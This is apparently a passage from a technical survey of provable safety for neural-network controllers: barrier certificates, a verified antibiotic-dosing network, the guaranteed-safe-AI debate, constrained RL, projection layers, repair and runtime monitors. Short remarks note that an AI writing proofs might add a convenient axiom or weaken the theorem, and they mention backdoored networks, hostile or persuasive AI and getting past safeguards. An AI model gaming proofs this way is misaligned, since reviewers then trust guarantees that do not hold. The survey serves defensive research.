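A barrier certificate describes S by a function h of the state that is negative everywhere outside S. For a system that moves in steps, h must satisfy these conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x;
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x;
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0 for the next state x′.

In the cruise-control example, h can be the smaller of the two numbers v and gap − v/0.3 − 6.

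Physical systems move continuously and have no next state. For them, Li and colleagues replace the last condition with one on the rate of change:

`∇h(x) · F(x) ≥ −α · h(x)` wherever h(x) ≥ 0

F(x) is the speed and direction in which the state moves under the policy's control, the left side is the resulting rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. With α = 0.5, h may fall by at most 2 per second when it is 4, and by at most 0.05 per second when it is 0.1. Even at the fastest permitted rate, h never becomes negative.

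Verifiers usually take a box of inputs, but S tends to have a curved boundary. In a box that contains S, the rate condition may well fail in the corners outside S, where it doesn't matter. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove that, for every x in the box, either h(x) is negative or the rate condition holds. Branch and bound can then prove or disprove this.

Engineers also use barrier functions as filters that correct a controller's actions while it runs, but the proofs described here are done entirely before deployment.

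### Learning a certificate and checking it

For a complicated plant, nobody can write down a suitable h, so researchers train a second network to serve as h, often together with the controller. A single violating state invalidates the certificate, so a low average error is not enough.

One method trains a candidate on sampled states, searches for states that break a condition, adds them to the training data and repeats. Li and colleagues say this typically needs a specially designed starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify.

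Certified training uses the verifier's bounds instead. The program divides the box into pieces and computes a guaranteed lower bound for each piece on the expression that has to be positive. The training loss is the average amount by which these bounds fall below zero. The bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise them. Where a bound stays negative, the program splits the piece and continues training. For a model of a drone moving in a vertical plane, certified training produced a network that the verifier could check five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples.

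Once training ends, the verifier tests all the conditions on the final weights. If training went badly, the certificate fails this test, so bad training can't produce a false guarantee unless the verifier is unsound.

The systems verified for unlimited time are still small. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) found no comparable work on unlimited time that handled networks of more than 30 units. For continuous motion, researchers had verified learned certificates only with simple linear controllers. Verifiers that run on graphics processors have since made larger problems feasible, though the worked examples from Li and colleagues have only one or two state variables.

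### A network that doses an antibiotic

Hospitals use vancomycin against severe infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose the doses and proved that it never takes the drug's concentration past a toxic limit, however many doses it gives.

Every 12 hours the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. The training data came from 50 simulated patients whom a rule-based program treated for 24 days.

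#### From a curve to a linear condition

The proof relies on a standard equation for the concentration t hours after a patient swallows a dose D:

`C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))`

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises, peaks and falls. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the time of the peak:

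`t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)`

D does not appear in this formula, so every dose peaks after the same delay. The height of the peak is p · D, where p depends only on the patient's constants. Let c be the present concentration, f(c) the dose that the network chooses and L the toxic limit. The network has to satisfy

`c + p · f(c) ≤ L` for every c between 0 and L

All the exponentials are inside p, which is a known number before the check starts, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output, as most verifiers require.

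In an invented example with kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the concentration from a dose peaks after about 2.6 hours, and each 1,000 milligrams adds at most 15.5 milligrams per litre. If the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and the present concentration is 15, the network may give up to about 1,600 milligrams. This is slightly cautious because the condition ignores the drug from earlier doses that the body eliminates before the new peak.

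#### The network check

The researchers wrote the condition in Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks. Vehicle generates queries for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and matching statements for Rocq, a proof assistant. People write mathematical proofs in Rocq, and a small core of the program checks every step. Generating the queries and statements from one file keeps the condition the same in both halves of the proof.

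Marabou checked the condition for ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kilograms, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. The condition holds for all combinations in these ranges, so the proof doesn't depend on predicting how the infection develops, but it is valid only if the patient stays within them. Many healthy adults have a white cell count below 7,500, so a recovering patient's count could fall below the range.

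Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, which forced a change to the specification. To prove that a sum is at most L, a verifier searches for a case where it is greater than L, so the researchers instead proved that the sum is strictly less than L. This is impossible when c already equals L, even with no dose, so they split the range of c. When c is at most 99% of L, Marabou checks the strict condition. Above that, it checks that the dose is smaller than a tiny value ε, which the proof treats as zero. The software that carries out the network's decisions must also treat such a dose as zero.

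#### The induction over doses

Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due, and that it is now c. The interval between doses is at least t*, so every earlier dose has passed its peak and their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most p · f(c). Until the following dose, the total is at most

`c + p · f(c) ≤ L`

The same argument then applies to the following dose. Sirman and colleagues proved this in Rocq for any number of doses.

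The printed theorem adds up only the doses the controller gives. Drug already in the blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but is missing from the later totals. This gap looks easy to close, because the amount left from that initial drug also falls over time.

#### What the proof leaves open

Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, a statement it uses without checking. Vehicle does not yet give Rocq a certificate it could check, and nobody has proved Marabou itself correct, so Rocq would still accept the theorem if Marabou had wrongly verified the network.

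The equation treats the body as one well-mixed compartment, although more accurate models of vancomycin use several. It also describes a drug that the patient swallows, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

Errors in the constants can matter just as much. The check uses a single value of V for all body weights, because a V that varied with weight would make the condition nonlinear. An operator who knows a patient's own constants can repeat the check with them. If V in the example above is 35 litres instead of 50, the permitted dose of 1,600 milligrams adds about 35 milligrams per litre instead of 25. The body eliminates some of the 15 already present before the peak, but the concentration still reaches about 47, over the limit of 40.

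Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, since their aim was to demonstrate the method. The theorem covers only overdoses, so a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

### Taking the network's specification from an existing proof

Sirman and colleagues built their invariant from scratch. For many machines, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe, and Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, reuses such proofs.

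It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. In the paper's cruise-control example, full braking is always permitted, and other accelerations are permitted only when enough distance remains. An engineer uses a logic for moving systems to prove that a car obeying this envelope never crashes, even if its controller picks arbitrarily among the permitted actions. The proof includes an invariant and covers continuous motion between decisions.

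A tool then converts the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the accelerations allowed in it. The network has to satisfy

`if the state is in the invariant, the network's output obeys the envelope`

Teuber and colleagues proved that if a sound verifier establishes this for a network, the network inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time. The condition −v ≤ a ≤ −0.3v from the earlier example is a very simple envelope of this type.

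Real envelopes are harder to check because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers' second method, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the problem into linear queries. If a query produces a possible counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region where the network is linear and tests the original curved condition there exactly. For an aircraft system, a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

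That system, like VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend, and each of its networks has 270 ReLU units. The researchers checked eight of the networks, one for each previous advisory, against intruders in level flight. They proved that the two networks that apply after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe. For these, the tool took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours to map every region of failing inputs and found 5,259 to 49,428 regions per network. In one case, a network that had advised the pilot to climb reversed its advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

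The two positive results leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and both networks failed in some encounters with climbing or descending intruders. The theorem requires a sound verifier, and the researchers' tool builds on nnenum, whose 2026 competition entry gave wrong answers. Independently checkable certificates would therefore be useful here too.

A test on airship steering shows that the effort can be worthwhile. Teuber and colleagues trained a controller that performed very well on average, then used their verifier to prove that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space. It was vulnerable to gusts too unlikely to have shown up in ordinary tests.

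### Small modelling errors over a long time

The cruise-control proof assumes that the controller reads the closing speed exactly. If the sensor reads 0.1 metres per second too low, the controller settles where the sensor reads zero but the true closing speed is 0.1, so the gap keeps shrinking by 10 centimetres every second. A car that starts 40 metres behind at a closing speed of 10 metres per second collides after about 70 seconds. Over an eight-second run, the same error would have reduced the final gap by only half a metre. A claim about unlimited time therefore depends more on the accuracy of the world model than a claim about a short run does.

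The remedy is to put the error into the model. Li and colleagues give a condition for this that uses a function V, which measures how far the system is from its desired state. Suppose each step reduces V by at least a fraction κ, and disturbances add at most ν. A system that starts with V ≤ ρ then stays there as long as

`(1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ ρ`, which means ν ≤ κρ

With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 50, the system can withstand disturbances of up to 5 at every step indefinitely. The simple cruise controller has no such margin, because it reacts only to the closing speed and never restores the gap after it shrinks.

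This works only for errors that someone thought to include. The model also keeps the vehicle ahead at a constant speed, so a proof based on it does not apply once that vehicle brakes.

### The guaranteed-safe-AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach from controllers to advanced AI in general. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

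- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In Vancomycert, these are the drug equation, the toxic limit, and the combination of Marabou and Rocq. Besides an absolute guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. They want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than omit any.

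Their main argument is that tests cannot justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles of autonomous driving are weak evidence of future safety if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars. The paper also cites civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders, however, work with materials they can measure and loads they can estimate. The dispute is whether anyone can model the surroundings of a general AI system comparably well.

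### The dispute over world models

Dangerous DNA has become the standard test case. According to Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody should expect DNA synthesis machines to come with a proof of safety, because predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said the missing knowledge would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and noted that we don't know what much of human RNA does.

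Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a proof if that limit is correct, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. For the virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a body. This rule would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it would still require a reliable model of how proteins interact. It also doesn't cover toxins, which can do harm without infecting a cell.

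Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, suggests in a comment on Ammann's post that the machine should make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. This is much easier to prove, since the machine only has to compare each order with the list. The board makes the biological judgement, which the proof does not cover.

Dickson also thought the proposal's supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that the proposal allows specifications to include probabilities of harm. The correction is fair, but a probability computed from a wrong world model is also wrong.

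The central disagreement is whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to prove anything useful. Consider a car travelling at 30 metres per second that reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The gap it needs depends on what the model allows:

| What the model allows | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead, also at 30 metres per second, brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared | 49 metres |
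| The vehicle ahead can stop instantly | 105 metres |
| An obstacle can appear anywhere on the road | No gap is enough |

Each row is more cautious than the one above, and in the last one no car that moves can be proved safe. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, dismisses the claim that useful models of this cautious type are feasible. Another commenter asks what such a model would look like for human psychology, which a persuasive AI system might exploit. Ammann does not offer one, and considers the approach unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She sees better prospects in well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains.

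This concession narrows the dispute considerably. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite closed domains to argue that the proposal is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile AI or person could do, even if nobody can prove the AI itself safe. This benefit is plausible but smaller than the original proposal suggests.

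Ammann also wants a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection seems too strong, because the proof assumes the model is right and the monitor gathers evidence about whether it is.

Some researchers hope to learn world models from data instead of writing them by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine a predictive model as it acts and build a simpler, symbolic version for verification, with a measurable error between the two. A proof could treat that error as a disturbance, like ν above. But a bound measured in familiar situations may not hold in new ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes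 that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to act on. Errors can also enter through the observations, the memory, the planning or later updates.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann leads it now. Its early 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper", which would let an output through only with a proof that the output met the specification.

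The programme has since changed course. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) announced that ARIA had dropped plans to fund a specialised machine-learning team, because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools for modelling and proof. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

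ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is starting with cybersecurity. Its page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do much of the proving. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system. The page still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

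ARIA says it made this choice because cyberattacks are an urgent problem and software offers fast feedback. The choice also makes the world model much easier to obtain. People designed the programming language and the processor, so they can write down exactly how both should behave, which nobody can do for a human body. The programme may therefore produce important results without settling whether the approach works in open environments.

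### What AI-written proofs change

Before AI could help, machine-checked proofs took so much expert labour that few projects could use them, and the effort grew steeply with the size of the system. The standard example of a system verified this way is seL4, the core of an operating system. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems built on verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

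AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which removes much of that labour. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the proof assistant checks the result. An AI can likewise propose thousands of candidate invariant sets or barrier functions, and a verifier can discard those that fail. This could provide VerSAILLE with proved envelopes for machines that have none.

Reviewers then have to focus on what the proof assistant accepts without proof. Ammann's thesis notes that as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. An AI told to produce a proof might succeed by adding a convenient axiom or weakening the theorem. Reviewers can catch this by reading the theorem and the list of axioms it depends on, which Rocq can print. For Vancomycert, the list would include Marabou's result for the network.

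The specification needs the same attention. The paper's explanation of how to round the exponentials swaps two cases, but the file that Vehicle reads states them correctly. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have approved the wrong condition.

AI can also help with the model. It could draft a version of the antibiotic proof with several compartments and delivery into a vein, and redo the induction. It could also search medical records for patients whom the equations fit badly. Doctors still have to use blood tests to measure whether the next patient eliminates the drug at the assumed rate.

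## Building limits into the policy

The proofs described so far mostly start from a finished network, and some fail because the network was trained only for good average performance. Developers can also build limits into the policy during development. They can train the network to avoid violations, add a final step that rules out forbidden outputs, or repair the network after a failed proof. Only some of these methods guarantee that the policy stays within its limits.

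### Training with a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and a limit d on the average cost:

`maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]`
`subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d`

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over many runs. The number γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight.

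The usual method turns the limit into a price. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a number known as a Lagrange multiplier, and keeps adjusting λ:

`new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))`

With a small step size η, the price rises slowly while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by two routes. The short route earns 10 points but breaks a glass in 50% of runs. The long route earns 8 points and breaks nothing. With a penalty of λ = 1 point per broken glass, the short route is worth an average of 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points, so the robot takes it. At λ = 5, the short route is worth 7.5 points, so the robot takes the long route.

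If d = 0.001, or one broken glass per 1,000 runs, and we ignore γ for the moment, the best policy within the limit takes the short route in 0.2% of runs and the long route in the rest. This earns slightly more than always taking the long route, and it breaks an average of one glass per 1,000 runs, exactly the limit. A fleet making 100,000 runs a day could break 100 glasses a day and still comply. A policy could also comply while always breaking a glass in a particular situation, if that situation arises only once in 1,000 runs.

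The factor γ weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 700 counts as 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009, so a policy that broke a glass at that step in every run would still comply with the limit.

Setting the limit d to zero would rule all this out in theory, but training can only estimate the average from a sample. A policy that breaks nothing in 1,000 test runs could still fail in about 0.3% of runs.

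### Results on simulated robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to such a model in simulated homes. It drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and included hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects close together, and hot stoves. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Most violations counted as 1 for each step on which they occurred.

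The baseline was a version of the model trained only to complete tasks. The researchers set the limit on violations at 20% of the baseline's total. For finding objects, the baseline had about 11.6 violations per run, so the limit was about 2.3.

| Task | Success, baseline | Success, cost limit | Violations per run, baseline | Violations per run, cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
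| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Violations fell by 84% in total, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. It also stayed fairly cautious when given tasks it could not complete, with 2.2 violations per run against 71.7 for the baseline. These are large improvements, but the robot still committed eight violations each time it fetched something, so the limit does not hold as a safety property.

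The average also depends on the surroundings. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials in the scenes, violations in the object-finding task rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 per run, always above the training limit of 2.3. The training scenes mattered too. A model trained in plain single rooms without the special hazards had 5.0 violations per run.

A newer method, *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), tries to assess safety in each state rather than on average. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid all future violations. Training improves only the task reward in states where the critic estimates that it can, and only safety in all other states. With a perfect critic, this would come close to a hard limit. But the actual critic learns from finite data, and its safety scores come from another model that rates each image on, for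 example, how close the nearest obstacle is.

On five benchmarks, the method had a lower cost than SafeVLA, ranging from 1.3 to 6.9 compared with 1.8 to 14.6. Tayal and Nambi give the average reduction as 57%, but they appear to have counted the cost on one benchmark as zero, while their results table lists it as 1.3. With 1.3, the average reduction is about 47%. On the benchmark where the method did best, 68% of runs reached the goal without a violation.

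*VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning of this kind treats safety as a soft objective and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on probabilistic outputs. It proposes an explicit constraint that applies while the robot is acting.

### Masking, clipping and projection

A designer can make some outputs impossible, whatever the network has learned. Many policies choose from a fixed list of actions by giving each one a score, which a function called softmax converts into a probability. Action masking sets the score of a forbidden action to minus infinity, so its probability becomes exactly zero. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for accelerating, coasting and braking, softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. If a rule masks accelerating, coasting and braking get 73% and 27%. The designer also needs a fallback for when the rules forbid every action.

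For an output that is a number, the simplest method is clipping. If z is the network's output and the car's acceleration must stay between −8 and 2 metres per second squared, the policy uses

`a = min(2, max(−8, z))`

Limits that involve several outputs at once require a projection layer, which replaces the network's proposal with the nearest allowed output:

`u* = the u in K(x) that minimises ‖u − f(x)‖²`

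Here f(x) is the proposal and K(x) is the set of allowed outputs for input x. For a single linear limit of the form a·u ≤ b, where a is now a vector of coefficients, there is a direct formula:

`u* = f(x) − a · relu(a·f(x) − b) / ‖a‖²`

If the proposal already satisfies the limit, the relu term is zero and the output doesn't change. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example that applies to a car's brakes. Suppose the rear braking force must not exceed the front one, and the network proposes 3 for the front and 5 for the rear. Then a = (−1, 1) and b = 0, so a·f(x) = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2. The layer subtracts (−1, 1) from (3, 5) and outputs (4, 4).

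With several limits, there is generally no direct formula for the nearest allowed point. Min and Azizan found a formula that always produces an allowed output, provided the limits are linear and independent and there are no more of them than outputs (a range with an upper and a lower end counts as one limit). *Pinet* (2025) handles a wider class of convex sets by describing each with two simpler sets that are easy to project onto. In a convex set, every point on the straight line between two allowed outputs is also allowed. The safe outputs for steering around an obstacle don't form a convex set, because going left and going right are both safe but their average causes a collision.

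Min and Azizan proved that networks with their layer can still approximate any continuous function that stays within the limits. Training can also run through the layer, so the network learns to work with the correction.

The layer's guarantee holds for any network weights, including those of a backdoored network, because the layer corrects the network's output. Rounding can push a result slightly outside the allowed set, so an engineer would project onto a slightly smaller set.

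### When allowed outputs still lead to a crash

Suppose a car is closing on a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second from 30 metres away. If it brakes immediately at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres and stops in time. Suppose the policy instead proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, which is within the clipping range. A mask that forbids any action causing a collision within the next second would also allow this, because the car would still be 9 metres away by then. But it would be closing at 22 metres per second and would need about 30 metres to stop, so no action within the clipping range could prevent a crash.

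Projection and masking therefore guarantee a condition on each output. They protect later states only if the allowed set excludes actions that make a later violation unavoidable. An invariant provides such a set. For the simplified cruise controller, the condition −v ≤ a ≤ −0.3v kept every state inside an invariant with a gap of at least 6 metres. If a final layer clips the acceleration to that range, the modelled car never hits the vehicle ahead, whatever the policy's 201 weights are.

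Invariants are hard to find for complicated machines. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids writing one down by using a backup policy, which steers the machine back to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. Before each action, the software simulates the backup policy from the current state. It then computes which actions would still let the backup policy return the machine to that region, and picks the one closest to the action the network proposed. The backup policy can itself be a trained network, and nobody has to prove that it always works, because the simulation checks whether it works from the current state.

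The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks that rewarded following a path that leaves the safe area. In one, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of a lane while the path swung out to 2.5 metres. In the other, a drone had to fly a loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. They trained each method ten times and ran each resulting policy 1,000 times:

| Method | Safe runs, vehicle | Safe runs, drone | Tracking error, vehicle | Tracking error, drone |
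|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 58.6% | 0.52 m | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 70.0% | 2.51 m | 10.62 m |
| High fixed penalty | 100% | 99.9% | 1.11 m | 1.14 m |
| Projection with learned backup | 100% | 100% | 0.53 m | 0.59 m |

The high fixed penalty also kept the vehicle safe in every run, but it offers no proof of safety, and the vehicle strayed about twice as far from the path. The theorem predicts projection's perfect score because the simulator follows the same equations as the layer. The score therefore shows that the software works, but it doesn't show that the equations describe a real drone in wind. The theorem also requires the machine to start in a state from which the backup policy can recover.

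Removing the projection layer after training the drone's policy cut the share of safe runs to zero, because the network had learned to rely on the layer's correction. Training the policy without the layer and adding it afterwards as a filter kept every run safe but made tracking 41 to 45% worse.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Training can also make a later proof easier, as set-based training did for one of the navigation controllers. This method gives the network a small box of states at a time, for example every state within ε of the measured one, and computes a zonotope that contains all the resulting actions. In the simpler version in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy learns to maximise roughly

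`predicted reward − (η/ε) · ln(width of the set of actions)`

where η sets how much the width matters. Consider two cruise controllers that both output −2 for a measured gap of 20 metres. If the sensor may be wrong by half a metre, the first controller's output ranges from −2.1 to −1.9 and the second's from −3 to −1. Their predicted rewards are the same, but the second has the larger penalty. Training pulls the ends of its range towards the middle, using a method that Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, developed for networks that learn from labelled examples.

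With set-based training, controllers remained verifiable under input errors up to nine times as large as with the other methods tested. One of those methods, adversarial training, uses individual worst-case inputs. It helped against the kind of attack used in training but did not improve the proven worst case. However, one drone trained with the set-based method flew more cautiously and reached its goal later, and the more elaborate version of that method took three to five times as long to train. The trained controller still has to pass a verifier, because a smaller set of actions may still contain an unsafe one.

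Property-driven training puts the specification itself into the loss, as certified training does for barrier certificates. If the cruise controller must output at most −3 over some region, the loss can be

`task loss + weight · max(0, upper bound + 3)`

where the upper bound comes from bound propagation. A bound of −2.6 adds a penalty of 0.4 times the weight. If the bound is sound and the penalty reaches zero over the whole region, the final weights provably keep the limit. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes related work that trains networks so that their outputs avoid forbidden regions.

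*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) extends the idea to whole runs by penalising growth of the reachable set. Early in training, this set can become so large that the penalty doesn't usefully guide training, especially over long runs, so Shen and Chou use a staged schedule to keep training stable.

### Repair after a failed proof

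Developers can retrain the network on each counterexample the verifier finds and then verify it again, as with learned barrier certificates, but this loop may never end. Each weight affects the output for many inputs, so a change that makes the cruise controller brake harder at 12 metres may make it brake less at 30 metres.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method, ReachECO, that changes only selected parts of a controller. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and use one fixed action in each. Such a controller can still learn by gradient descent, and it runs as a digital circuit built from small lookup tables. The repair works as follows:

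1. Compute the reachable set forward in boxes until some box leads to an unsafe state.
2. Search for another action in that box's cell that avoids the unsafe state.
3. If no action works, the mistake happened earlier. Go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
4. Combine the changes. Each cell can have only one action, so two repairs may conflict. A solver looks for an assignment that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller.
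5. Patch the circuit and resume the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If the cruise controller outputs −2 in a cell where it should output −4, the patch adds −2 in that cell and exactly zero everywhere else.

Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller the method returns as repaired is safe in the model, either up to the chosen horizon or for unlimited time. They also proved that the method always ends, though it may return "unknown". If it searches all actions and the solver doesn't time out, it finds a repair whenever one exists that can be verified using its approximate reachable sets.

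The method certified all nine controllers in the experiments:

| Task | Controllers certified | Time | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 5 | About 19 seconds on average | Rose from 2,434 to 3,861 on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | Unchanged for two, slightly higher for one |
| Steering past obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 seconds | Not listed |

The cruise-control time is for runs in which the researchers specified only that a collision was unsafe. When they also supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the average time fell to 2 seconds. The increase in reward suggests that the original cruise controllers performed poorly, so we should not expect repair to improve a good controller.

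Kresse and colleagues point out that no entry in the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP verified the docking benchmark for its full range of starting states. The researchers covered a larger starting region and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps until it docked. But they trained their own controllers, whose cells make the analysis easier, so the result doesn't show that the competition's network could be repaired. One of the three controllers needed no changes. Another had been safe in only 76% of sampled runs from the starting region, and the method repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

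The steering controller had completed 1,000 test runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The researchers could not tell whether the tests had missed a rare failure or the verifier's approximations had produced a false alarm. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the controller.

Other repair methods did less well on the cruise-control task. Retraining on counterexamples also produced certified controllers, but it changed about 97% of the behaviour, compared with 8% for ReachECO on the same type of controller when both methods were given the states from which a crash is unavoidable. Fine-tuning against a formal safety requirement for 200,000 steps never produced a controller that was safe in every test. REASSURE, which attached a small patch network to an ordinary ReLU network, changed only 1.2% of the behaviour, but the researchers could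 not certify the result because the verifier did not support its structure.

All three tasks have few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when a mistake occurs many steps before the violation. These results give no evidence that the method could repair a vision-language-action model.

### Proofs after an update

Repairing, fine-tuning or quantising a controller changes its weights, and so its digest. A proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones unless someone can show why it still holds.

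ReachECO's patches leave the controller identical outside the changed cells, so a proven limit on single outputs still holds there. A proof about whole runs needs more work, because a new action in one cell can take the system into states it never reached before. The method therefore resumes its analysis after each patch.

Fine-tuning normally changes weights throughout the network. If the changes are tiny, a bound on their total effect may fit within the old proof's safety margin, as in the earlier quantisation example. Otherwise the developer has to run the verifier again, which is practical for a small controller trained with verification in mind, such as the navigation controller that CORA verified in 2.3 seconds.

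A projection layer gives the developer more freedom, because Yun and colleagues proved their guarantee for any task network, and that network can be retrained as often as necessary. The layer, the backup policy and the equations must stay the same, and no later step may alter the action. The proof should therefore identify those components by their digests, and the signed manifest should include those digests. If the manifest covered only the drone's task network, it would still match after somebody removed the layer, and the drone would then break its limit in every run.

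A policy trained only with a cost limit has no proof that an update could invalidate, but its measured violation rate applies only to the weights that the researchers tested. After an update, the developer has to repeat the tests and record the new results with the new digest. If a release process signs every update automatically but runs the verifier or the tests only once a quarter, most of its policies will have valid signatures but evidence from an older version.

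## Runtime monitors that override a controller

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a running system and reports, blocks or replaces actions that break a rule. Like a projection layer, it works regardless of the policy's weights, so it can stay in place when the developer updates them. But unlike a proof, it can use only the record of the run so far when deciding on the next action, which limits the rules it can enforce.

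### What stopping a run can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out these limits for monitors that can do only one thing, which is to stop a program whose next step would break the rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so each run must keep or break the rule by itself.
2. The program might end at any moment. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope that later steps will put things right.
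3. The monitor has to act after a finite time, so every violation must show up in a finite part of the run.

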